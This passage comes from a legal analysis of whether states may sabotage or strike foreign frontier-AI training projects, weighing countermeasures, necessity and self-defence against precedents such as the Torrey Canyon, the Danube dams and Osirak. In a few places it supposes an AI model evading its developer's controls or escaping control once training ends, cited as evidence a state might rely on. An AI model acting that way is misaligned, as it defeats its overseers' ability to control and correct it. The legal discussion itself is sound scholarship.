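If these articles were applied to a dangerous training run, the host state would have to require prior authorisation, base its decision on a risk assessment and notify the states likely to be affected. It would then have to wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to authorise the run. If they asked for consultations, the host state would have to seek a solution that fairly balanced their interests with its own. It could withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, but would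 still have to cooperate in good faith.

These rules are difficult to extend to AI for several reasons. The articles never became a treaty, and not all of their detailed procedures are customary law. They also apply only to harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences", because the Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary and social policies. They clearly cover smoke that drifts across a border. It is less clear that they cover a model that shuts down a foreign power grid, because it causes physical harm through computer networks and perhaps through the choices of the people using it. The articles do not address loss of military advantage, the other fear behind MAIM.

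The ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change supports a broader view of state responsibility for private activity. The Court said a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to take appropriate action on greenhouse gas emissions, including by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels. Because the wrongful act is the state's own failure, a claimant does not have to attribute every company's emissions to the state. A state worried about AI could make the same argument against a government that licensed a dangerous project without safeguards. But the Court relied partly on climate treaties and broad scientific agreement. AI has no comparable treaties, and there is much less agreement about its risks.

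Timing is a further problem. Under Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. The Commission also distinguishes a breach from preparation for one. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Czechoslovakia spent months building the works needed to divert the Danube, but the ICJ found no breach until Czechoslovakia diverted the river. By analogy, a training run that might produce a catastrophic model would not yet put a state in breach of a duty to prevent the catastrophe.

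A state can breach a procedural duty before anyone suffers harm. In 2015, the ICJ held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a road along its border with Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant cross-border harm. If a similar duty applied to AI, a host state that approved a dangerous project without assessing it would already be in breach. Showing such a breach is probably the most promising way to establish a wrong under general international law before a disaster.

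It would not justify much sabotage, however. A countermeasure may seek only compliance with the duty breached, so the acting state could press for a risk assessment or consultations but not for the end of the project. Once the host state had made a proper assessment and consulted, the countermeasure would have to stop, even if training then resumed. A 30-day outage would also be hard to call proportionate to a missing assessment, because proportionality depends mainly on the injury already suffered. The acting state could reply that its right to a warning was important because the possible harm was so great.

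### A future AI treaty

A treaty could solve the timing problem by making the risky conduct itself a breach. Suppose states promised that nobody on their territory would train a model above a certain size without international inspection. A host state would break its promise as soon as a company began an uninspected run above that size, whether or not the model proved dangerous. If the treaty required only reasonable efforts, the acting state would also have to show that the host state had not tried hard enough to stop the company.

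No such treaty exists. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable models can be.

The treaty would also affect which states could respond to a breach. Under Article 42, every party to a multilateral treaty may count as injured if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, because each state accepts limits on the understanding that the others will too. A treaty limiting AI training could fall under the same rule, so any party could take countermeasures without proving that the project had specifically harmed it.

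States might still decide not to allow unilateral responses. Members of the World Trade Organization must obtain authorisation before suspending trade concessions to a member that has not complied with a ruling, and an AI treaty could require similar approval. Alternatively, the parties could consent in advance to other parties disabling a prohibited cluster. An operation within the limits of that consent would not need to qualify as a countermeasure. Neither arrangement would bind a state outside the treaty.

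### Countermeasures by third states

A state might want to respond to a breach that injured another state. For example, it might disable a cluster whose model had harmed a neighbouring country with no cyber forces of its own. Lawyers call this a third-party or collective countermeasure, and its legality is disputed.

Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued in 2019 that states that were not directly injured may take countermeasures to support the injured state. France rejected the idea the same year. New Zealand is open to the possibility that an injured state may ask others for help with countermeasures in limited circumstances, a position that *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) places between Estonia's and France's. Canada has not found enough state practice or *opinio juris* to conclude that such countermeasures are lawful. Poland and Costa Rica support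 them for breaches of obligations owed to the international community as a whole, and Ireland accepts them in limited circumstances.

The 2001 articles do not settle the question. The International Law Commission found several relevant precedents, including the European Community's trade sanctions against Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982 and flight bans against Yugoslavia in 1998, but called the practice "limited and rather embryonic". Those measures were mainly economic sanctions and suspended air links, so they are weak precedents for breaking into a foreign company's computers.

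Dias (2024) concludes in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* that a state with no direct or indirect injury has no right to take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Such a state may help the victim take its own countermeasures, provided the help does not otherwise breach international law. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) think the trend is towards collective countermeasures. They warn that allowing joint action only in self-defence would give governments a reason to exaggerate incidents as armed attacks. They also want agreed criteria to prevent erratic use. CCDCOE reads Estonia's view more cautiously, as a proposal for developing the law.

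The strongest argument for collective action over AI would rely on an obligation owed to the whole international community. The ICJ recognised such obligations in its climate opinion, and a project that endangered everyone might justify a similar one for AI, though no government appears to have claimed that one already exists. If one did, Article 48 would let any state demand that the host state stop its breach, but it would not settle whether an uninjured state could disable the cluster.

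### What the host state may do after unlawful sabotage

If the acting state had no valid defence, the host state can demand that it stop and make full reparation. In case 4, reparation would normally include compensation for the 20,000 chips. In case 1, a host state that regarded copying as a breach might demand that the acting state delete the weights, although it would be hard to verify that no copy remained.

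The host state can also respond with lawful acts of retorsion, such as expelling diplomats, stopping voluntary aid or imposing an embargo. It does not first have to prove that the sabotage was unlawful. An embargo that violated a trade treaty would need a further justification, for example as a countermeasure.

A host state can still take countermeasures after the sabotage has ended if the acting state owes reparation. In case 3, it could do so on day 31, once its developer was running normally again. If the two states had submitted the dispute to a court with the power to bind them, the host state could not take countermeasures as long as the acting state took part in the proceedings in good faith.

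The host state need not respond in kind. It could suspend a treaty benefit or temporarily disable computers in the acting state. The International Law Commission thinks a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it involves the same or a closely related obligation, so causing a similar outage at a cluster in the acting state might be proportionate. Legally, the host state would be suspending its duty to respect the acting state's sovereignty, but a private company in the acting state might suffer most of the harm.

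A host state might respond to sabotage of its AI developers with countermeasures, which could lead to escalation. It has no right to do so if the sabotage was itself a lawful countermeasure. But each government may sincerely believe that the other acted unlawfully first, and both may refuse to accept a court's jurisdiction.

### Proving who carried out the sabotage

In the five test cases, the host state can prove that the acting state's agencies carried out the operation. A state is responsible for what its agencies do, even if they exceed their orders. A real operation might involve criminals or contractors. The host state would then usually have to show that they followed the acting state's instructions or were under its direction or control. Evidence that the acting state had paid them in the past would not be enough. If the acting state publicly adopted the operation as its own, the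 operation would count as its act under Article 11 even without such proof.

The United Nations experts stressed that tracing an attack to servers in a country does not prove that its government was responsible. They recommended considering the incident's technical features, scale, impact and wider context, and encouraged the states involved to consult each other. Australia distinguishes factual attribution, legal attribution and the political decision to make an accusation. It says each state may attribute unlawful cyber activity at its sole discretion, but should act reasonably on the facts before it.

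International law does not set one standard of proof for countermeasures, but CCDCOE reports that international courts tend to require "clear and convincing evidence". A state taking countermeasures has no general duty to publish its evidence. Keeping the evidence secret protects intelligence sources but makes it harder to persuade other governments, and the state is still responsible if it takes countermeasures against the wrong state.

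In Case 2, the host state must first show that someone corrupted the training and that the poor result was not simply an engineering failure. The developer will probably hold most of that evidence, and may be reluctant to share details of its methods or admit that an intruder gained access.

Gekker and colleagues address part of this problem by proposing trusted channels through which governments and AI companies could exchange threat intelligence and incident reports, as well as coordinated plans for responding to attacks. The experts they consulted ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, after a deterrence strategy. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells security services to AI developers and could benefit from several of the recommendations. Faster reporting would still help a government preserve evidence before accusing another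 state.

The paper mainly proposes sanctions and diplomatic measures, which are usually acts of retorsion. The United States could therefore announce them in advance and use them even if other governments disputed whether the sabotage was unlawful. If a declared policy also included disabling foreign computers, the United States would still have to identify a breach each time, call on the responsible state to comply, and keep its response proportionate and below the threshold of force.

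## The plea of necessity as a defence of safety-motivated sabotage

For a state that sabotages an AI project out of fear, the plea of necessity is a better fit than countermeasures, because it does not require the host state to have done anything wrong. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) explain in *The Plea of Necessity* that the plea depends on the threat, regardless of who is behind it. A state may even infringe the rights of another state that had no part in creating the danger. The acting state could therefore disable a developer's cluster without proving that the developer works for the host government or that the government failed to supervise it.

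The conditions are strict. Under Article 25 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may not plead necessity unless:

- its act is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it infringes, or of the international community as a whole;
- the obligation it breaches does not exclude the plea;
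- it has not itself contributed to the situation.

The International Court of Justice held in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) that a state pleading necessity must meet all the conditions for the plea and is not the sole judge of whether it has done so.

### An oil tanker and two dams

In March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian tanker, ran aground off Cornwall and spilled large amounts of oil. After other attempts to deal with the oil failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn what was left on board. It gave no legal justification, but stressed that the danger was extreme and that bombing was a last resort. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller 2017) reports that neither the owner nor any government protested, and that lawyers often cite the incident as a precedent for necessity.

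Britain's bombing of the Torrey Canyon in 1967 is an imperfect precedent for sabotaging an AI project. Oil was already in the sea, so Britain did not have to predict a spill, whereas the harm from an AI project has not yet happened. The ship lay on the high seas, so Britain did not enter another state's territory, but a data centre is on the host state's territory. The bombing also removed the danger permanently, while a sabotaged developer can start again.

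The Danube case is closer, because it concerned a large project whose dangers were disputed. Hungary stopped work on the joint dams in 1989, fearing for the river's floodplain and for Budapest's drinking water. The Court readily accepted that protecting the environment was an essential interest, but it rejected the plea on almost every other ground:

- Hungary's fears were uncertain. Its own Academy of Sciences had reported that nobody could yet evaluate the environmental effects, and that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after completion.
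- It had other options. It could have discharged gravel into the river to counter erosion or treated the river water for drinking. The extra cost of these measures made no difference.
- Negotiations were under way that might have changed the project or extended its deadlines.
- Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. In 1989 it asked for the work to go faster, then suspended it three months later.

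The Court never decided which side's scientists were right. A court could likewise reject a plea of necessity for sabotaging an AI project without deciding how dangerous the project was.

### Acceptance of the plea in cyberspace

Under Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition, a state may act out of necessity against a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, "whether cyber in nature or not", if this is the sole means of safeguarding that interest. The rule is worded as a permission, whereas Article 25 is a prohibition with exceptions. Rule 26 also omits Article 25's conditions on harm to other states and on the acting state's own contribution to the peril. Schaller notes that the Manual's commentary includes both conditions, so the two tests are much the same in substance. In 2017 he knew of no state that had invoked necessity in response to a cyber incident.

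CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* quotes eight governments that accept the plea for cyber operations: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Most have responses to cyberattacks in mind, and none of the quoted statements mentions AI development. France refers to protecting a vital interest "against a cyberattack", which would not describe a company training a model. Norway's position in the United Nations compendium follows the Tallinn wording and covers perils of any kind, so it is easier to extend to a training run.

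*The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann 2023) describes the sort of incident these governments probably expect. Technicians see pressure surging in a Norwegian gas pipeline, which will burst within hours. They trace the malicious software to a server near Moscow but cannot tell who runs it. Norway can measure the danger, knows roughly how long it has, and could probably stop the attack by destroying that one server. A state that fears a foreign AI project would have trouble showing any of this.

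### Essential interests

Older versions of the doctrine protected only the existence of the state, but the modern test covers other essential interests too. The Netherlands counts the electricity grid, the water supply and banking among them, and Germany holds that every state has an essential interest in protecting its citizens from serious physical harm. If a model could kill large numbers of people, the acting state would easily meet this condition. It could also rely on an interest of the international community as a whole, since a model that nobody could control might endanger every country.

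Lahmann thinks that only a state that itself faces the emergency should be able to plead necessity. This would rule out a state acting purely to protect others, but not one responding to a danger to everyone, since that danger threatens the acting state too.

The other motive in the test cases, fear that the host state will use the model to dominate others, is harder to fit into the doctrine. Political independence is an essential interest, but it is much more doubtful that keeping pace with a rival's technology is one. International lawyers such as Sarah Heathcote want some consensus among states before an interest counts as essential. The host state could also argue that its own security depends on the model. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the plea as a defence for breaching an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State", but in an arms race each side believes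 that it is in greater peril.

### Whether a small chance of catastrophe is a peril

The likelihood of human extinction from AI is disputed, though its gravity is not. Some of the most striking warnings come from people inside the companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, publishes the newsletter. A state pleading necessity would stress that such people know the technology and have little to gain from frightening the public about their own employer.

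Other experts put the risk much lower. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

Under Article 25, the gravity of a peril does not make up for its low probability. A risk analyst would consider even the median figure alarming, because a 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people is equivalent, in expected deaths, to the certain loss of 400 million. In the Danube case, however, the International Court of Justice treated gravity and certainty as separate requirements, and found that "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough, however grave the peril might have been. Germany lowers the threshold of gravity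 for the most important interests, but does not say that a less likely harm would also be enough.

The acting state could reasonably reply that it may only have to establish a risk of disaster, because the Court also said that the word "peril" evokes risk. If engineers agreed that a bridge had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing today, few people would call the danger a mere apprehension. The Czech Republic, following the commentary on Article 25, asks only that the peril be clear on the evidence reasonably available at the time.

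This argument works for the bridge because the engineers can test the bridge and largely agree. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are personal judgments that vary widely, and they usually concern AI in general over years or decades. A state that sabotages one company has to show that this company's model is dangerous. Hubinger's warning would not help it do so, since he judged current models low-risk. Test results showing that the model evaded its developer's controls would be far better evidence than any survey.

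In the test cases, the acting state fears that nobody may be able to control the new model. Unless the state can show more than this fear, the plea would probably fail at this step in both case 2 and case 3, because this is the kind of apprehension the Court rejected.

### Imminence and what outsiders can see

Imminence normally means that the harm is close in time. The Court added in the Danube case that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable when the state acts. A state could therefore rely on the threat of a distant catastrophe, but only if the catastrophe is bound to happen, and hardly anyone claims that about a particular training run.

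The Tallinn Manual offers a test that is easier to meet, under which a peril is imminent when the "window of opportunity" to prevent it is about to close. A state might argue that it must disable the cluster now, because once the model exists the developer can copy it to other sites and nobody can recall it. The Manual adds that a state may act only if a reasonable state would do so in similar circumstances. Schaller doubts that this test reflects customary law for necessity. He also warns that it makes early action easy to justify, since a state can nearly always say that it would have lost its chance by waiting.

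Caroline Foster, a legal scholar whose work Schaller discusses, would interpret imminence more generously when science cannot yet tell whether something is harmful than when the harm depends on what a person decides to do. This distinction favours a state that fears loss of control over a model, because the uncertainty is about how the model will behave. A state that fears domination would get less leeway, because it is predicting a decision by the host government. Schaller is wary of extending the generous reading to uncertain cyber incidents, because doing so could increase the risk of escalation.

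The acting state also has to know what is happening inside the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary on MAIM, questions whether the United States and China can reliably judge each other's progress. The usual indicators are computing power, chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter as much and is much harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. Intelligence services would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and governments may hide their progress or spread false information about it.

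A state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that China was racing towards superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud service. Or the United States might not learn of a new kind of model until too late. AI Frontiers accepts that MAIM could work with better indicators and clear thresholds for action.

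The Court's test requires the acting state to establish the peril, so poor visibility into a project counts against that state. Under the window test, poor visibility can count in the state's favour, because a government that cannot see into a project can never be sure that it will get another chance to act. This is a good reason to prefer the Court's test, or at least to take the Manual's requirement of reasonableness seriously. A reasonable state would hesitate to disable a foreign company's systems over a chip purchase that has several innocent explanations.

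The speed of AI progress makes the plea even harder to establish. If the dangerous stage of a project lasts months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the acting state has time to negotiate. If it lasts days, foreign intelligence agencies may not notice until it is over. The plea is strongest between these extremes, when other states can see the danger but have too little time for diplomacy.

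### Other ways to avert the danger

Most pleas of necessity fail because the state had another option. James Crawford, who oversaw the final drafting of the 2001 articles, said that "only" means "only". Lahmann lists several failed pleas. In 2004, for example, the ICJ was not convinced that Israel could protect itself only by building its security barrier along the route it had chosen. A tribunal hearing a claim over Argentina's financial crisis observed that there are always many ways to deal with such events.

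A state worried about a foreign AI project can lawfully ask the host state to stop the developer under domestic law, propose inspections or go to the Security Council. On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A state that ignored such talks and sabotaged the project would be in much the same position as Hungary, which abandoned the dams while negotiations were under way. But a framework that would take a year to develop would not be a real alternative if the state had good evidence that a catastrophe was a month away.

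Litigation might also stop a project. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit shows that a court can at least be asked to halt development openly, without covert sabotage. But it may fail or take years, and in some countries such a suit would be hopeless.

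Developers sometimes slow down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This makes it harder to argue that only sabotage can slow a developer. But one company's restraint does not bind its competitors, and a state could hardly rely on it for long.

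The same announcement raises a more serious problem for the plea. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. If the acting state fears advanced AI in general, the 30-day outage in case 3 might gain it very little. If it fears this particular model, the outage delays the model by up to a month but does not prevent its arrival.

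Case 2 is no more permanent, because the developer may train another model. Covert corruption also carries some risk of making a model less predictable, which could worsen the loss of control that the sabotage is meant to prevent.

An act that only postpones a disaster does not obviously "safeguard" anything, so the acting state would need to explain what the extra time was for. A 30-day outage might be defensible if inspectors were due in two weeks, or if researchers needed the time to finish a safety test. Repeated sabotage could delay a project for longer, but each operation would need its own justification, and the time gained would give the state more opportunity to find a lawful solution.

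Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel argue that courts apply the only-way test too strictly, because a complex crisis needs a combination of measures and so no single measure will ever be the only way. They also warn that judges who know how a crisis ended can too easily identify something the government should have done instead. Lahmann accepts the second criticism but thinks the first matters less for cyber incidents, which usually have a single source. AI development resembles an economic crisis more than his pipeline example, because many companies in several countries are working towards similar models. The first criticism is therefore relevant to AI, though it would help the acting state only if sabotage were part of a plan that could work.

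Lahmann suggests that states prepare a series of steps in advance, starting with measures on their own networks and normally including notice to the other state before they intrude on its systems. A government that had followed such a plan would deserve the benefit of the doubt. If it feared AI-run cyberattacks, it would first have to consider whether it could protect its own hospitals and power companies. In case 2 the acting state gives no warning. It could argue that a warning would have defeated the operation, but then it must also explain why asking the host state to stop the project would have been useless.

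### Harm to the host state

Even if sabotage is the only way, it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the host state. Schaller finds little evidence for this condition in older state practice. Britain and Russia, for instance, do not appear to have weighed the other side's interests in the incidents that lawyers cite as precedents. But in 1997 the ICJ listed it among conditions that reflect customary law, and the Czech, French and Dutch positions all include a version of it.

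In case 3, whether the condition is met depends on what the 50 million users do with the model. Inconvenience, even for a month, would not defeat the plea. If banks or hospitals depended on the service and had no substitute, the plea would be very hard to sustain. The acting state would also have to explain why it shut down the whole site if it objected only to the training, since the plea covers only what is strictly necessary.

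The acting state has a better argument in Case 2, because the public service keeps running and the harm falls mainly on one company. That argument could weaken if the developer released the corrupted model and businesses came to rely on it.

The host state could reply that leadership in AI is itself an essential interest. If the acting state fears loss of control, it has a good answer, because an uncontrollable model would also endanger the host state's people. If the acting state fears domination, it cannot give that answer, because it would be sacrificing the host state's security to protect its own, and Article 25 gives it no general right to do so.

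### An acting state that is racing too

The states best able to sabotage a frontier AI project are likely to have frontier projects of their own. This may prevent them from pleading necessity, because a state cannot do so if it has contributed substantially to the situation.

If the acting state has subsidised its developers, relaxed their safety rules and announced that it intends to win the AI race, the host state can argue that this is why its own developer is hurrying. Hungary lost partly because it had recently asked for the dams to be finished sooner. A state that sabotaged a foreign developer for moving too fast, after urging its own companies to speed up, would face a similar objection. It could reply that the foreign project was much more reckless and would have gone ahead anyway.

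Paddeu and Waibel would also require some fault, such as negligence, before a contribution defeats the plea. This requirement could help a state that had only sold chips to the developer years earlier or published research that the developer used. It would do little for a state that had knowingly chosen to race.

A country with no frontier developers has probably contributed least to the danger, but it may lack the means to disable a developer abroad. If it asks a state that is racing to build frontier AI for help, the helper's legal position depends, according to Lahmann, on an old dispute about whether necessity makes an act lawful or merely excuses the state that commits it. On the first view, supplying a cyber tool for a justified operation is also lawful. On the second, the helper would need a plea of its own, which might fail because of its part in the race. Lahmann considers both views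 arguable but thinks the text of the 2001 articles favours the first. If the helper in effect carried out the operation itself, it would need its own defence on either view.

### Force and compensation

Article 26 bars any defence for breaching a rule of *jus cogens*. Lawyers disagree about how far this prevents a state from pleading necessity for a use of force. The African Union treats the whole prohibition of force as *jus cogens*, but the commentary on the 2001 articles names only aggression, the gravest kind of unlawful force. This leaves some room to argue that necessity could excuse a minor use of force. In 1999 Belgium relied partly on necessity to defend NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia before the ICJ, which later dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the argument.

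The Tallinn Manual leaves open whether necessity can justify the use of force. Schaller takes the stricter view that only the rules on force itself, such as those on self-defence and Security Council authorisation, can permit it. Most governments would probably agree, so necessity is a poor defence for destroying the chips in case 4 and almost certainly no defence for the missile strike in case 5. Cases 2 and 3 normally fall below the threshold of force, so Article 26 does not bar the plea.

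The host state might still object that the operation was a coercive intervention, which the Friendly Relations Declaration prohibits "for any reason whatever", and argue that those words exclude a plea of necessity. That is a respectable argument, although the declaration was written long before the 2001 articles and does not mention necessity.

Even if a plea of necessity succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate for material loss, and Hungary accepted in the Danube case that it would have to compensate Czechoslovakia in any event. The $144 million of computing lost in case 3 is a modest price for averting a catastrophe, and an offer to pay it would be some evidence that the acting state was sincere. In case 2, a state that paid would have to admit to an operation it had designed to look like the developer's own failure.

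Article 27 also limits how long the operation may last. Once the danger has passed, the duty to respect the host state's rights applies again in full. If the developer abandoned the dangerous training run on day 10 of the outage in case 3, the acting state would have to end the outage then instead of waiting until day 30.

### The best case for the plea, and the fear of abuse

A state could make a strong plea on different facts. Suppose the host state's own regulator publishes tests showing that a model will almost certainly escape control once training ends in three weeks. The host government refuses to intervene, and a veto blocks action in the Security Council. A country with no competing project then disables the training cluster, which serves no public users, and immediately explains why. It offers compensation and restores the machines as soon as inspectors have secured the model.

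That operation would be hard to condemn. A rule with no exceptions would require a government to let its people die rather than interfere with a foreign company's computers. In the Danube judgment, the Court recalled the maxim *summum jus summa injuria*, which warns that applying the law to the letter can produce the greatest injustice. The plea of necessity exists for such cases. If the host state had broken no rule, no other defence short of force, including countermeasures, would cover the operation.

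Real cases are unlikely to be so clear, and governments have misused the plea before. Germany invoked necessity when it occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914. During the drafting of the 2001 articles, Britain warned of "very serious abuse" across international relations. The risk of abuse is greater than with countermeasures, because a state pleading necessity does not have to accuse its target of wrongdoing. Two rivals that feared each other's AI projects could both invoke it. Schaller expects frequent use of the plea in cyberspace to increase the risk of misunderstanding and escalation.

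He proposes special rules for cyber emergencies, perhaps beginning with a political code of conduct. His model is the 1969 convention on intervention at sea against oil pollution, which states adopted soon after the Torrey Canyon disaster. It requires a state to consult the others affected, keep its measures proportionate and notify those concerned, and it provides for compensation and the settlement of disputes. Under similar rules for AI, governments would have a record to cite when they claimed to have had no other choice. However, consultation would be riskier than it is with an oil spill, because a developer that hears of a planned operation can copy its model to another country within hours.

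## When force against a data centre could be lawful

A state that fires missiles at a foreign data centre cannot justify the strike as a countermeasure, and a plea of necessity would almost certainly fail. Unless the host state consents, the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. Even when the Charter allows force, the law of armed conflict also limits what the state may target.

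A strike on a data centre is lawful only if it satisfies both the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict, which lawyers treat as separate tests. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that the law of armed conflict binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A state repelling an invasion still may not bomb a school, and an illegal war remains illegal even if the invader bombs only tank columns.

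### Self-defence and imminence

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state must report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and customary law requires its force to be necessary and proportionate.

Read strictly, Article 51 permits force only after an attack has begun. The United States, Britain, Australia and Israel, among others, think a state may also act against an imminent attack. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, opposes reinterpreting the article. The ICJ has not settled the disagreement, but in *Armed Activities* (2005), a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, it held that Article 51 does not permit force beyond its strict limits to protect "perceived security interests".

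The classic statement of imminence comes from a dispute over a private ship. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The incident resembles the test cases in that the threat came from private people on American territory, not from the American government, but it differs in that the rebels were already fighting.

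Some lawyers now give less weight to how soon an attack is expected. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed several factors for judging whether an attack by a non-state group is imminent. They include how likely the attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender will have another chance to stop it with less harm to others. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, endorsed these factors on Britain's behalf in 2017.

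Rule 73 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition permits self-defence against an imminent cyber armed attack. To judge imminence, most of its experts would ask whether the defender is about to lose its last chance to act, an idea the Manual also applies to necessity. They also required the attacker to be clearly committed to attacking.

Preventive force goes further, because a state uses it against a threat that may only develop later. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that the United States might have to act even if the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. A UN panel on collective security disagreed in 2004, writing that a state with good arguments for preventive action should take them to the Security Council. Most governments share that view.

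The table applies each standard to a training run that another state fears.

| Standard | When a state may use force | Could a training run qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading of Article 51 | After an armed attack has begun | No |
| *Caroline* formula | When an attack is about to happen and leaves no time to deliberate | Only if someone is about to attack with the model |
| Last chance to act | When an enemy has committed itself to attacking and the last opportunity to stop it is passing | Only if the host state has decided to attack and needs the finished model to do so |
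| Preventive force | When a serious threat may develop later | Possibly, but few states accept this standard |

### The Osirak reactor

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the closest precedent for destroying a technology project before it becomes dangerous. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed the French-built research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons to use against it, and that the reactor would soon contain fuel, after which an attack could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

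A state that feared an AI project could make a similar argument about timing, because destroying the cluster achieves little once the developer has copied the finished weights elsewhere.

The Security Council unanimously rejected Israel's justification. In Resolution 487, it strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and considered Iraq entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour. Britain's delegate echoed Webster in saying that there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence.

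The Security Council noted that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections, while Israel had not joined the treaty. No comparable inspectors visit AI developers. The acting state could therefore argue that it had no peaceful way to check what the developer was doing. The host state could reply that it had broken no promise, since no treaty restricts training.

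The success of the Osirak attack is also disputed. Some American officials praised it after inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme in 1991. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack had prompted Iraq to start that programme. A government that lost a commercial cluster to a foreign missile might likewise move its AI research into secret military sites.

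### The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites

Governments were more divided when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025 and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Israel called Iran's nuclear programme an imminent and existential threat, and also argued that the two states were already in an armed conflict. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel.

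Russia, China and Brazil condemned the strikes. President Emmanuel Macron of France said the American strikes had no legal framework, although he shared the aim of keeping nuclear weapons from Iran. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Israel was doing the "dirty work" for others, and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, denied that the American strikes broke international law. The Security Council did not condemn the strikes, but the United States could have vetoed any resolution that did.

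These reactions weaken the consensus of 1981 without replacing it with a new rule. Both attackers relied on self-defence against Iran, which had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in 2024, and neither claimed a general right to destroy dangerous technology. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had also found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations the day before Israel attacked. A state that bombed an AI developer could hope for the same tolerance from its allies, but it usually could not cite earlier attacks by the developer's home state or a treaty breach.

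### Whether a training run can be an armed attack

A state that fears domination has to show that the host state intends to attack it. Training a model may give the host state a powerful weapon, but acquiring a weapon is different from using it. The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and its monopoly was not an armed attack. Accepting Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a bid for dominance can count as an act of war would therefore require a large change in the law of self-defence.

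Bethlehem's factors help the acting state only a little. It could argue that the possible harm is enormous and that it will have no later chance to act once the model exists, but it would still have to show that an attack was likely. A private company that trains a general-purpose model has usually given no sign of planning an attack, and its government may not have decided what to do with the model.

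Loss of control is even harder to treat as an armed attack, because there may be no attacker. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ considered whether Iran had aimed a missile and mines specifically at the United States. If a model acted against everyone's wishes, nobody would have aimed it at anything. The United States and several other governments accept self-defence against armed groups in a state that is unwilling or unable to stop them, but other states dispute this. Supporters of the doctrine have in mind people who have attacked or are about to attack, so extending it to software that may become uncontrollable would take several steps.

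A training run could become part of an imminent attack in narrow circumstances. Suppose the host state's armed forces have decided to use the new model to disable the acting state's air defences and power grid before an invasion. Training will finish in three days, and the acting state has intercepted the orders. That state could reasonably argue that the training cluster is a weapon in its final stage of preparation.

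Even with a right of self-defence, the defending state would still have to show that bombing the cluster was necessary. If its cyber forces could reliably shut the site down for 30 days, as in case 3, that would probably be enough to disrupt the invasion without killing anyone, which weakens the argument for a physical strike. A missile would be easier to justify if the cyber operation was likely to fail or the host state could restore the cluster within hours.

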